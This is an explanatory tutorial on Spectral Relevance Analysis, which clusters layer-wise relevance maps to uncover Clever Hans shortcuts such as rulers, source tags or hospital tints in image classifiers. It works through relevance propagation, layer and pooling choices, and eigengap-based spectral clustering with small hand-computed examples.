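# Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy): finding unknown shortcuts in a classifier and judging whether a cluster is a real one

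## Why a classifier can be right for the wrong reason, and why single heatmaps do not settle it

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is a method for finding what an image classifier relies on. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and most current ones are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. For each of many images, SpRAy computes a map of the parts that contributed to the classifier's answer. It then groups similar maps, so a person can inspect a handful of groups instead of thousands of images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, after finding classifiers that scored well on tests for reasons nobody had intended.

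Researchers call this kind of success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, retell how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's expression and posture. Hans's answers were correct, but he could not answer when he could not see a human face.

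### A shortcut in a table of counts

Suppose a plant clinic trains a classifier to sort photographs of leaves into "diseased" and "healthy". Staff usually lay a ruler beside a diseased leaf to measure the spots, and they seldom bother with a healthy one. The clinic's 1,000 photographs divide like this:

| | Ruler in the picture | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Healthy | 10 | 490 | 500 |

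The ruler is a confounder, which in this literature means a feature that correlates with the class label but is not what the label describes. (Causal inference uses the word more narrowly, for a common cause of two things, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains.) If the classifier uses the ruler to decide, the ruler is a shortcut and the resulting behaviour is a Clever Hans effect.

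Each photograph can have a class label and a confounder label, which is 1 if the ruler is present and 0 if it is not. A group is all the samples that share both labels, so the four cells of the table are four groups. The two cells of 10 are minority groups, in which the usual pairing of ruler and disease does not hold. These definitions follow *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026). Some confounders, such as background colour, have no natural "present" and "absent", so Delzer and Bender pick one value to call 1.

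A classifier that ignores the leaf and answers "diseased" whenever it detects a ruler would be right on 980 of the 1,000 photographs. If the clinic draws its test photographs from the same collection, the test accuracy will also be about 98 percent, and a classifier that uses the spots and is right 95 percent of the time in every group will score lower. Splitting the photographs at random does not help, because the training and test sets will have the same bias.

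The failure appears only when someone computes accuracy for each group. The ruler classifier gets 100 percent in each large group and zero in each small one. Its average group accuracy, the mean of the four, is 50 percent, and its worst group accuracy is zero.

Delzer and Bender used these same proportions on real data. They took microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals whose images differ in tint, and arranged the data so that hospital correlated with diagnosis. The classifier was right on 99 percent of the 200 validation images. On a test set with equal groups, its accuracy was 55.3 percent overall and 9.2 percent in the worst group. The validation set held only two images from each minority group, and the classifier's only errors were on both images from one of those groups. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because the network had memorised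 the few exceptions and scored 100 percent in every group.

### Correlation, use and legitimacy

The table of leaves supports only the claim that rulers and disease occur together in these photographs. The claims that the classifier uses the ruler and that it should not do so each need separate support.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "spurious correlation" for a property of the data and "shortcut" for a model's reliance on one. A spurious correlation does not always lead to a shortcut. In two of the face-photograph tasks that Delzer and Bender built, the confounder matched the class label 98 percent of the time. Worst-group accuracy fell to 7.3 percent when the task was to detect a smile and the confounder was the opacity of a watermark, and to 38.2 percent when the task was to detect blond hair and the confounder was gender. Delzer and Bender attribute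 the difference to networks' tendency to learn simple features first, since a watermark is much simpler than gender. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate that cause, but it does show that equally strong correlations can lead to quite different degrees of reliance.

Whether a classifier's use of a cue is legitimate depends on the task. Waterbirds tend to appear in front of water, which is a spurious cue if the task is to recognise the bird by its body. If the task is to sort the same pictures by habitat, the classifier should use the water, and the plumage becomes the spurious cue. Similarly, the ruler would be a fair cue if the clinic wanted to know which leaves its staff had already measured. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) also argue in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that calling a feature an artefact often depends on what people expect of the model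 and on expert knowledge.

Group accuracies are good evidence of whether a classifier uses a confounder, but only if somebody has already identified and labelled that confounder. If nobody at the clinic had noticed the rulers, the table would have a single column. To find an unidentified confounder, an analyst needs another record of what the classifier relied on.

### Attribution maps and layer-wise relevance propagation

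An attribution map gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a score for how much it contributed to a single prediction. A heatmap shows these scores as colours over the image.

SpRAy in its original form takes its maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, devised. LRP starts with the classifier's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it has divided the whole score among the inputs. Each share is called relevance. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ through a connection of weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution to $j$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and its relevance is

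$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

The fraction is neuron $i$'s share of everything that flowed into $j$. Since the shares at each neuron add up to one, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of the inputs add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

This is the conservation property.

A network small enough to work by hand shows the rule in action. Let it have three inputs, each 1 if present in the photograph and 0 if not: spots, ruler and green tissue. It has two hidden neurons, each of which outputs its weighted sum, or zero if that sum is negative:

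- first hidden neuron: spots + 3 × ruler
- second hidden neuron: 2 × spots + ruler − green tissue
- output: 2 × first hidden neuron + second hidden neuron

A score above 5 means "diseased". For a diseased leaf with a ruler beside it and some green tissue left, all three inputs are 1. The hidden neurons have values 4 and 2, and the output score is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10.

Going backwards, we assign the first hidden neuron a relevance of 8 and the second a relevance of 2, because 8 of the 10 points came through the first and 2 through the second. The first neuron received 1 from the spots and 3 from the ruler, so its relevance of 8 splits into 2 and 6. The second received 2, 1 and −1, which add up to 2, so its relevance of 2 splits into the same three numbers.

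| Input | Through the first neuron | Through the second neuron | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ruler | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Green tissue | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. The relevances add up to the output, and the ruler has the largest share.

Checking that the sum is correct tests little more than the arithmetic. Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing the score satisfy conservation, and some of them make no sense. For example, dividing the score in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, would count the green tissue as evidence of disease. The plain rule also fails when the contributions to a neuron cancel out, because the denominator is then zero. A common fix is to add a term, ε, that keeps the denominator away from zero.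 *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies this fix to tissue images.

### Reading heatmaps one at a time

With the ruler removed from the same photograph, both hidden neurons equal 1 and the output falls to 3, so the network classifies the diseased leaf as healthy. The relevances are 4 for the spots, −1 for the green tissue and 0 for the ruler. The heatmap therefore shows the relevance on the spots, where a plant pathologist would want it. Yet the network misclassifies every diseased leaf of this kind that lacks a ruler, and it would classify a healthy green leaf as diseased if a ruler were beside it (the score is 6).

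A sensible heatmap from an image without the shortcut therefore proves very little about the model. Delzer and Bender note that not every input contains the confounder and the analyst does not know which ones do, so ruling out a bad strategy takes many maps. The number depends on how rare the confounder is. If it appears in one image in 200, an analyst who reads 50 maps at random has a 78 percent chance of never seeing it, and needs about 600 maps for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The source tag that one of Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifiers used to identify horses was far more common, appearing in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

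The analyst also has to recognise the shortcut in a heatmap. People tend to look at the object, and a little relevance along the edge of the picture is easy to dismiss as noise. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed one such shortcut when they manually inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes in the dataset, and found it only when they clustered the maps. Their neural network accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it.

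In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs to which they had added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, always linked to one class. They called a model spurious if adding the artefact to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into the linked class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10 percent. They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among participants not warned about artefacts, the median rating of the spurious models was 4 without any explanation and 3 with attribution maps. The maps raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. Among those who were warned, the median with attribution maps was also 3.

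The attribution maps also gave false alarms, so relevance on a feature does not prove that the classifier depends on it. The team ran normal models on images with the hospital tag and compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, on an index where the team calls 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high.

The study also found that, on images without the tag, maps from spurious and normal models resembled each other only weakly for three of the four attribution methods. This result is harder to interpret. It suggests there was some difference to see, but a practitioner has only one model and no normal model to compare it with. The study did not test LRP or cluster the maps, so its results are stronger evidence against single heatmaps than against SpRAy. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to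 evaluate explanations when the signal is unknown, and takes the milder view that some explanations may be effective.

### Why a named concept is not enough

Other methods leave the single prediction aside and test how strongly a model responds to a particular concept. The best known use concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced. To test for rulers, an analyst collects images with a ruler and images without one, records the network's activations at some layer for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The weights of that classifier form a vector $v$, the direction in which "ruler" lies at that layer. The model's sensitivity to the concept is then

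$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v$$

or how fast the output changes as the activations $a$ move in that direction. Both sets of images should normally come from the same class, since otherwise the direction picks up the disease along with the ruler.

This approach can work well for a suspected shortcut. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, the only participants who rejected a spurious model were those who received a warning and saw concept scores. Their median rating was 2.

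But the procedure starts with someone sorting images by whether they contain the feature, which nobody can do for a feature that hasn't been identified yet. Testing known concepts in the hope that a hidden shortcut will change their scores doesn't help much either. Adebayo and colleagues compared the scores of ordinary clinical concepts in normal and spurious models and found no statistically significant difference. An attribution map doesn't require guessing the feature in advance, but it explains only one prediction.

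SpRAy groups relevance maps so that the analyst doesn't have to read them one by one. In the procedure Lapuschkin and colleagues describe, the analyst first computes a relevance map with LRP for every sample of interest, then shrinks the maps to a common size. Spectral clustering groups the maps by their pairwise similarities. It also produces a series of eigenvalues, and a large jump between two successive ones (an eigengap) is a sign of well-separated clusters. The analyst looks through the clusters and works out what the images in each have in common. An optional last step plots the maps as points on a plane to show the clusters.

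## Making the attribution maps: samples, method, layer and resolution

SpRAy can only find differences that the maps contain, so the analyst makes several of the most important decisions before any clustering. One is to use relevance maps instead of the images themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues got a single dense cloud, arranged by scene and colour, when they ran the same clustering on the horse photographs, but the tagged photographs separated from the rest when they used relevance maps from the classifier that relied on the source tag.

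### One class and one output score

Analysts usually take one class at a time. If they analysed maps from every class together, the largest differences would be between classes, such as horses and aeroplanes, and the clusters would mostly reproduce the class labels. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) examined a skin-lesion classifier and clustered only the melanoma images, to find different ways of arriving at that one diagnosis. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise analysed each of their 20 classes separately.

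The analyst also has to choose between training images and held-out ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the test set. Delzer and Bender computed attributions for all training and validation images because they wanted labels for both sets. In most of their datasets, each of the smallest groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images, so using both gave the clustering 10 examples of each instead of 2. But a network may have memorised its rare training images, and their maps may then differ from those of new images of the same kind.

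LRP starts from a single number, but a classifier with several classes produces a score for each. For melanoma images, it makes sense to start from the melanoma score, even when the classifier gets the image wrong. If the analyst used the highest-scoring class instead, the misclassified images would have maps for a different class, and the same feature could have positive relevance in some maps and negative relevance in others.

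For example, the face photographs used with Delzer and Bender's smile classifier each had a watermark in the corner, usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. In the "not smiling" map for one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth had positive relevance and the watermark negative. In maps for "smiling", a bold watermark had strong positive relevance. Clustering maps for the two scores together could separate these watermarks even though the classifier treats them the same way.

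### The attribution method and its propagation rule

Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, sort attribution methods into four families:

- Perturbation methods change parts of the input and measure the effect on the output.
- Sensitivity methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change with each input.
- Decomposition methods, including LRP, divide the output score among the inputs.
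- Surrogate methods fit a simpler model that imitates the classifier around one input, and explain that model instead.

In principle, SpRAy can cluster maps from any of these methods, but they measure different things. In the three-input leaf network, the gradient is 4 for the spots, 7 for the ruler and −1 for the green tissue, whether or not the photograph contains a ruler. LRP gives the ruler a relevance of 7 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Clustering the relevances would therefore separate a photograph with a ruler from one without, while clustering the gradients would put both at the same point. In a deep network, the gradient varies more from image to image, so clustering gradients rarely hides the difference completely.

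Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with gradient maps on a network that played Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The network had learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through it. LRP put relevance on the ball, the paddle and, later in training, the tunnel. The gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself and did not respond to the tunnel. Several of the researchers had helped devise LRP, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

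LRP is itself a set of rules, and the choice among them changes the maps. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the relevance that neuron $i$ receives from neuron $j$, and the plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts of the contributions. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. For the diseased leaf with a ruler and some green tissue, the plain rule gave relevances of 4, 7 and −1, while this setting gives about 3.3, 6.7 and 0. The total is still 10, but the map no longer shows the evidence against disease, so later clustering cannot group leaves by it.

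Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 throughout their photograph network, which keeps the negative evidence. For the game network they used α = 1 and β = 0, except in the lowest layer. They used a different rule there because the game's black background has pixel values of zero and would otherwise have received no relevance.

The horse classifier with the source-tag shortcut also needed its own rules because it was a Fisher vector model, not a neural network. This older design summarises descriptions of many small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. In the last step of the attribution, the team spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which made the heatmaps coarser than the neural network's.

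Anders and colleagues stress that the rule should match the type of layer, and criticise software that offers only the plain rule or the ε variant. They are concerned with explaining individual predictions well, which may not be enough for SpRAy, or even necessary. Delzer and Bender tried several configurations and found that readable heatmaps of face photographs did not necessarily produce useful clusters. On a synthetic dataset called Squares, less readable maps often produced very clear clusters.

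They attribute this to SpRAy's need for patterns that are consistent within a group and different between groups. A smudge in the same corner of every ruler photograph would work well, however ugly it looked. The observation comes from trial and error, without a measure of heatmap quality, but it is a good reason not to choose a rule by eye alone.

### Input pixels or an internal layer

LRP computes a relevance for every neuron it passes on its way back to the pixels. In the leaf network, it assigned relevances of 8 and 2 to the two hidden neurons before it assigned any to the inputs. An analyst can therefore cluster the scores at an internal layer without running a separate attribution method.

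The main reason to do so is that an input heatmap shows little beyond where the relevance is. Pahde and colleagues describe SpRAy on input heatmaps as limited to well-localised biases, which put high relevance in similar places from image to image. A source tag that is always near the bottom of the picture fits this description, but a ruler that staff lay wherever there is room or a colour tint that covers the whole image does not.

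A tint poses a further problem because it shares its pixels with the features the classifier should use. Internal layers can help because they separate features by kind as well as by position. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks, consists of channels that each apply one learned filter at every position in the image. Each channel therefore responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs.

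Suppose one channel in a tissue classifier responds to purple tint and another to cell shape. Two images might each have a relevance of 10 on the same patch of cells. In the first image, 9 comes through the tint channel and 1 through the shape channel, and in the second the reverse is true. Their input heatmaps could be identical, even though their channel scores, (9, 1) and (1, 9), are far apart.

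Pahde and colleagues compared the two approaches on melanoma images with ResNet50, a widely used image network. They summed relevance over the colour channels to get the input maps. They got the internal scores by taking the largest relevance value in each channel after the third of the network's four main blocks. They clustered both by cosine distance, which compares the pattern of the scores and ignores their overall size.

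The input maps produced clusters of images with artefacts in a consistent place, such as the black circle left by a microscope. The internal scores also produced a cluster of images with rulers, and the microscope cluster they produced was more varied. On the plot of input maps, the ruler images were scattered throughout.

This is good evidence that an analysis of input maps alone can miss a shortcut. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the team picked the ruler images from a cluster they had already found using the internal scores. The comparison would have missed any group of images that could be found only from the input maps.

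Unlike "tint" or "shape", a real channel may not stand for one nameable feature. Pahde and colleagues point out that several neurons may represent the same concept and that one neuron may respond to several unrelated ones. A group of images can still share a recognisable pattern across many such channels. The analyst cannot interpret the scores by looking at them directly, because, as Delzer and Bender note, only relevance at the input or in the first few layers makes a heatmap that people can interpret. After clustering a deep layer, the analyst has to go back to the original images to find out what a cluster contains.

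### Relevance through chosen channels

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), a variant of LRP, makes internal scores easier to interpret. The analyst chooses one or more channels in a layer and propagates relevance back only through them. This produces a concept-conditional map $R(x \mid \theta)$, where $x$ is the image and $\theta$ is the set of chosen conditions.

The leaf network's relevance table already contains two such maps, in the columns for the first and second hidden neurons. Their sum is the ordinary relevance map.

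For the tissue images, one backward pass through the tint channel and another through the shape channel would give two heatmaps over the same cells. The total relevance in each map would show how much of the overlapping relevance came from each feature. The method doesn't identify in advance which channels to choose. An analyst can try each one, but a layer with hundreds of channels would require hundreds of maps per image.

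Delzer and Bender used CRP software to compute the attributions for SpRAy, and tried the raw scores, averages for each channel and downsized versions. They chose CRP to match an earlier implementation they used as a reference, so their results are not a test of whether CRP produces better clusters than plain LRP.

Pahde and colleagues describe an extension for concepts that are spread over several channels. It represents the concept as a direction $h$ in the layer, such as a concept activation vector, and starts the backward pass there with

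$$R(x) = a(x) \circ h$$

where $a(x)$ holds the layer's activations and $\circ$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The resulting heatmap shows where in the image the concept is. The team used it to locate rulers and plasters on skin images and pacemakers on chest X-rays. Because a concept activation vector needs examples with and without the concept, this kind of map is more useful after SpRAy has suggested a concept than before.

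### How deep to go

The choice of layer affected the SpRAy labels more than any other setting Delzer and Bender varied. On Squares, deeper layers were the wrong choice, even though they are the obvious ones to try first because networks tend to represent complex concepts in them.

Each image in Squares shows a small red square on a plain background, with some noise added. The classifier must tell whether the square is dark or bright, and the confounder is background brightness. Delzer and Bender clustered the maps of one class at layer 6 and at layer 12, the second-to-last layer of their network. At layer 6, images with bright and dark backgrounds formed separate clusters. At layer 12, the larger group split further, and the arrangement followed background brightness less closely.

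On three other datasets, the last few layers usually worked best. The confounders there were the opacity of the watermark on faces, the tint of tissue images from different hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles. Delzer and Bender suggest that a simple feature such as background brightness is more distinct in the earlier layers. That fits the results, although a late layer worked best for the hospital tint, which is also a fairly simple feature.

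Pahde and colleagues found that the choice of layer also matters in a different task. They trained concept activation vectors at several layers and used them to pick out images with a known artefact. Unlike vectors from early layers, those from late layers could find X-rays with pacemakers. The experiment used activations instead of relevance, so it supports this general point more than any particular setting for SpRAy.

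None of this gives a rule for choosing the layer in advance. Delzer and Bender found suitable layers by examining many plots, and they knew which confounder they were looking for. An analyst who doesn't know the confounder cannot tell which layer is right, so it is safer to cluster the scores from an early, a middle and a late layer and inspect what each one separates.

### Pooling, padding and normalising

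Relevance maps at a classifier's input are usually too large to cluster easily. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for photographs took images of 227 by 227 pixels, so each map had 51,529 scores even after they summed the three colour channels. They divided each map into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and summed the relevance in each cell, which left 400 numbers. This made the clustering faster and, they report, more robust. Summing also preserves LRP's conservation property.

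They reported qualitatively similar results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50. On a 227-pixel image, the cells would be about 45, 23 and 5 pixels wide, so the finding covers a broad range of cell sizes. But it comes from one collection of photographs, whose best-known shortcut was a tag in a fairly constant place. A small or faint shortcut could still be lost in a large cell.

Two small maps show what summing keeps and what it loses. Each has 16 pixels, with spots at the top right and a ruler at the bottom left:

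$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\4&0&0&0\\0&4&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0&2&0\\0&0&0&2\\2&2&0&0\\2&2&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first map the relevance falls on separate marks along the ruler, and in the second it covers the ruler evenly. Summing each quarter turns both into the same map:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Pooling relevance into cells preserves its rough location but loses its texture. The analyst had already removed the colour information by adding up the red, green and blue scores. Positive and negative relevance in the same cell also cancel out, so a cell with +5 and −5 looks the same as an empty one.

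Keeping location has a cost when the shortcut moves. Here are four leaf photographs after summing:

| Photograph | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler at left | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Ruler at right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| No ruler | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ruler at left, low score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The straight-line distance between the first two maps is 11.3, while each is 8 away from the map without a ruler. Clustering based on these distances would therefore be unlikely to put the two high-scoring ruler photographs together. The scattered ruler images in Pahde and colleagues' plot of input maps are consistent with this effect.

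Normalising changes which of these maps count as alike. The map of the low-scoring ruler photograph has the same pattern as the first map at a quarter of the strength. Without normalising, it is 6.7 away from the first map and 3.6 away from the map without a ruler. If the analyst divides every map by its total, the two maps with the ruler at left become identical, and each is 0.94 away from the map without a ruler. The map with the ruler at right is also 0.94 away from those two, so normalising does not correct for differences in the ruler's position.

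Whether to normalise the maps depends on whether the strength of the prediction should affect the clustering. Normalising groups images by pattern rather than partly by the classifier's score, but it also enlarges the noise in maps that contain hardly any relevance. Dividing by the total is risky if positive and negative relevance nearly cancel, because the total is then close to zero. When drawing the game heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this by dividing by the largest absolute value. Cosine distance, which Pahde and colleagues used, makes rescaling unnecessary because multiplying a map by a positive number does not change the distance.

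Maps of differently shaped photographs must also be made the same size before clustering. Centring a portrait map of 300 by 400 pixels on a blank square of 400 by 400 leaves a blank strip 50 pixels wide on each side, so on a 20 by 20 grid a tag in the left corner moves two and a half columns inwards. Stretching the map to a square would keep the tag in the corner but change its proportions. Either method can make one shortcut look like two. Lapuschkin and colleagues found two clusters for the source tag, one of portrait and one of landscape photographs, and the difference in shape is a likely reason. Blank strips added to a finished map cannot affect the prediction, unlike the image padding that their aeroplane classifier had learned to use.

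At an internal layer, the analyst can instead pool over positions, which keeps the kind of feature and discards its location. If some channel responds to rulers, a ruler then gets a similar score wherever it appears. The analyst can pool by taking the maximum or the average. A channel with a relevance of 8 at one of 16 positions and 0 elsewhere has a maximum of 8 and an average of 0.5. A channel with a relevance of 0.5 at every position has the same average, so averaging can't distinguish a small, decisive object from a faint overall tint. The maximum can, but it ignores negative evidence, so a channel with −8 at one position and 0 elsewhere scores 0.

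## Grouping the maps: similarity graph, eigenvalues and cluster boundaries

Once the maps are the same size, each one is a list of numbers, such as the 400 cell totals that Lapuschkin and colleagues kept for each photograph. SpRAy groups these lists by spectral clustering, which links each map to the maps most like it, then divides the resulting network into clusters with few links between them.

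### Linking similar maps

The network is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points joined by links, with one point for each map. If $h_i$ is the map of sample $i$, Lapuschkin and colleagues set

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } h_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This relation is not always mutual. A map unlike all the others still has $k$ nearest neighbours, but it is probably not among theirs. To make the links symmetric, the team replaced both $w_{ij}$ and $w_{ji}$ with the larger of the two, so an unusual map keeps its links. The resulting weights form the matrix $W$.

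For $k$ they used $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, following Ulrike von Luxburg's 2007 tutorial on spectral clustering. With 500 maps and the natural logarithm, $k$ is about 6. A cluster with no links to other maps must contain all $k$ neighbours of each of its members, so it needs at least $k + 1$ maps. If only five photographs share a shortcut, their maps will have links to other maps, however distinctive they are.

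A link can also have a strength. Delzer and Bender describe a version that keeps only the links between nearest neighbours and weights each one with a Gaussian kernel:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the leaf example, the map with the ruler at left was 8 away from the map without a ruler and 11.3 away from the map with the ruler at right. With $\sigma = 4$, the two similarities are 0.14 and 0.02. With $\sigma = 16$, they are 0.88 and 0.78, so the graph hardly distinguishes the maps.

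Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried using the distances between neighbours instead of ones and zeros, and got very similar results. In their data, which maps were linked seems to have mattered more than how strong the links were.

### From the graph to coordinates

The degree of a sample is the sum of its link weights, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$. Placing the degrees on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix gives $D$, and the graph Laplacian is

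$$L = D - W$$

To see why this matrix helps, give each sample $i$ some number $x_i$. Then

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2$$

The result is small when linked samples have similar numbers. An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers $u$ that $L$ only rescales, so that $Lu = \lambda u$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the lists that change least across links. If the graph has several disconnected pieces, a list that is constant within each piece doesn't change across any link, so its eigenvalue is zero. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of disconnected pieces, which is always at least one.

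In their analysis of photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the normalised symmetric Laplacian, which adjusts for samples having different degrees:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2} = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. They chose this form partly because it makes eigenvalues comparable between sets of different sizes, which they needed to compare classes. Delzer and Bender use $I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ holds the weights $s_{ij}$. For the same weights, the two normalised forms have the same eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{d_i}$ in each entry.

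The analyst then takes the $m$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and makes them the columns of a matrix. Row $i$ of this matrix contains $m$ new coordinates for sample $i$, called its spectral embedding. An ordinary clustering algorithm can then group the rows.

Clustering the maps directly would be simpler. Delzer and Bender point out that the 2019 paper gives no explicit reason for using a similarity graph instead, and suggest that one advantage is that spectral clustering can handle clusters that are not compact. Suppose staff at the plant clinic laid the ruler anywhere along the bottom of the picture. Maps with the ruler at opposite ends would have little in common, but each would resemble maps with the ruler in a nearby position. A chain of similar maps could then connect all the ruler photographs. The chain would break if the staff used only the two corners.

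### Six photographs worked by hand

In an example with six leaf photographs, numbers 1 to 3 show a ruler and have similar maps, so each is linked to the other two. Numbers 4 to 6 have no ruler and are also linked to one another, so the graph is two separate triangles.

Every sample has degree 2. Within a triangle, the Laplacian has 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, which gives the eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3. The whole graph therefore has the eigenvalues

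$$0,\ 0,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3$$

Two eigenvalues are zero because the graph consists of two separate triangles. Their eigenvectors can be chosen as (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), up to scale. If the analyst uses these as coordinates, all the ruler photographs are at (1, 0) and all the others are at (0, 1), so any clustering algorithm will separate the two groups.

Now suppose that photographs 3 and 4 also resemble each other, perhaps because the ruler in photograph 3 is partly out of the frame. One link joins the triangles, and the Laplacian becomes

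$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 3 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are

$$0,\ 0.44,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 4.56$$

Only one eigenvalue is still zero, because the graph is now in one piece. The eigenvector for 0.44 is approximately (0.46, 0.46, 0.26, −0.26, −0.46, −0.46). As a check, multiplying the first row of the matrix by this eigenvector gives 2 × 0.46 − 0.46 − 0.26 = 0.20, which is 0.44 × 0.46. The signs still separate the ruler photographs from the others, but the values for photographs 3 and 4, which the new link joins, have moved closer to zero.

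To use the eigengap, an analyst reads the eigenvalues from the smallest upwards and counts how many come before the first unusually large difference, $|\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i|$. In both graphs that gap follows the second eigenvalue, so the count is two. Adding more links, each between a different pair of photographs, gradually changes the reading:

| Links between the triangles | Eigenvalues | Gap after the first | Gap after the second |
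|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 0.44 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 2 | 1 |

With three links, the gap after the first eigenvalue is larger than the gap after the second, so the same method now gives a single cluster. The two triangles are still there, but they have too many links between them for the eigengap to show them as separate clusters.

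### Reading the eigengap in real data

Lapuschkin and colleagues showed the same fading on a larger scale, with an example adapted from von Luxburg's tutorial. They drew numbers from four normal distributions centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8, using three different standard deviations in turn.

With a standard deviation of 0.2, the samples formed four disconnected groups and the four smallest eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4, about 0.6 percent of each distribution lies past the midpoint between it and a given neighbour. The four smallest eigenvalues were no longer all zero, but a clear gap still followed them. At 0.8, about 11 percent lies past the midpoint, and no distinct gap remained. The data still came from four distributions, so a missing eigengap does not prove that a classifier has only one strategy.

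Real maps rarely give eigenvalues of exactly zero, and the gap between eigenvalues may not indicate a single number of clusters. For the horse classifier that relied on the source tag, there were noticeable gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue, so an analyst could reasonably count three clusters or four. This fits the plot, where two clusters of tagged photographs stood apart from one main cloud, and a group of photographs with show-jumping hurdles formed part of that cloud. For the neural network's maps of the same horses, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one connected cloud.

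The same Fisher vector model also recognised aeroplanes partly by plain, uniform background in the upper part of the picture, especially the top left. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional plot of the maps, but report that it was less apparent in the eigenvalues. The eigengap is therefore a useful guide to how many clusters to try first, but it can't rule out further patterns.

### Letting an algorithm draw the boundaries

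The spectral embedding gives each sample coordinates but does not set the boundaries between clusters. Four common algorithms do this in different ways.

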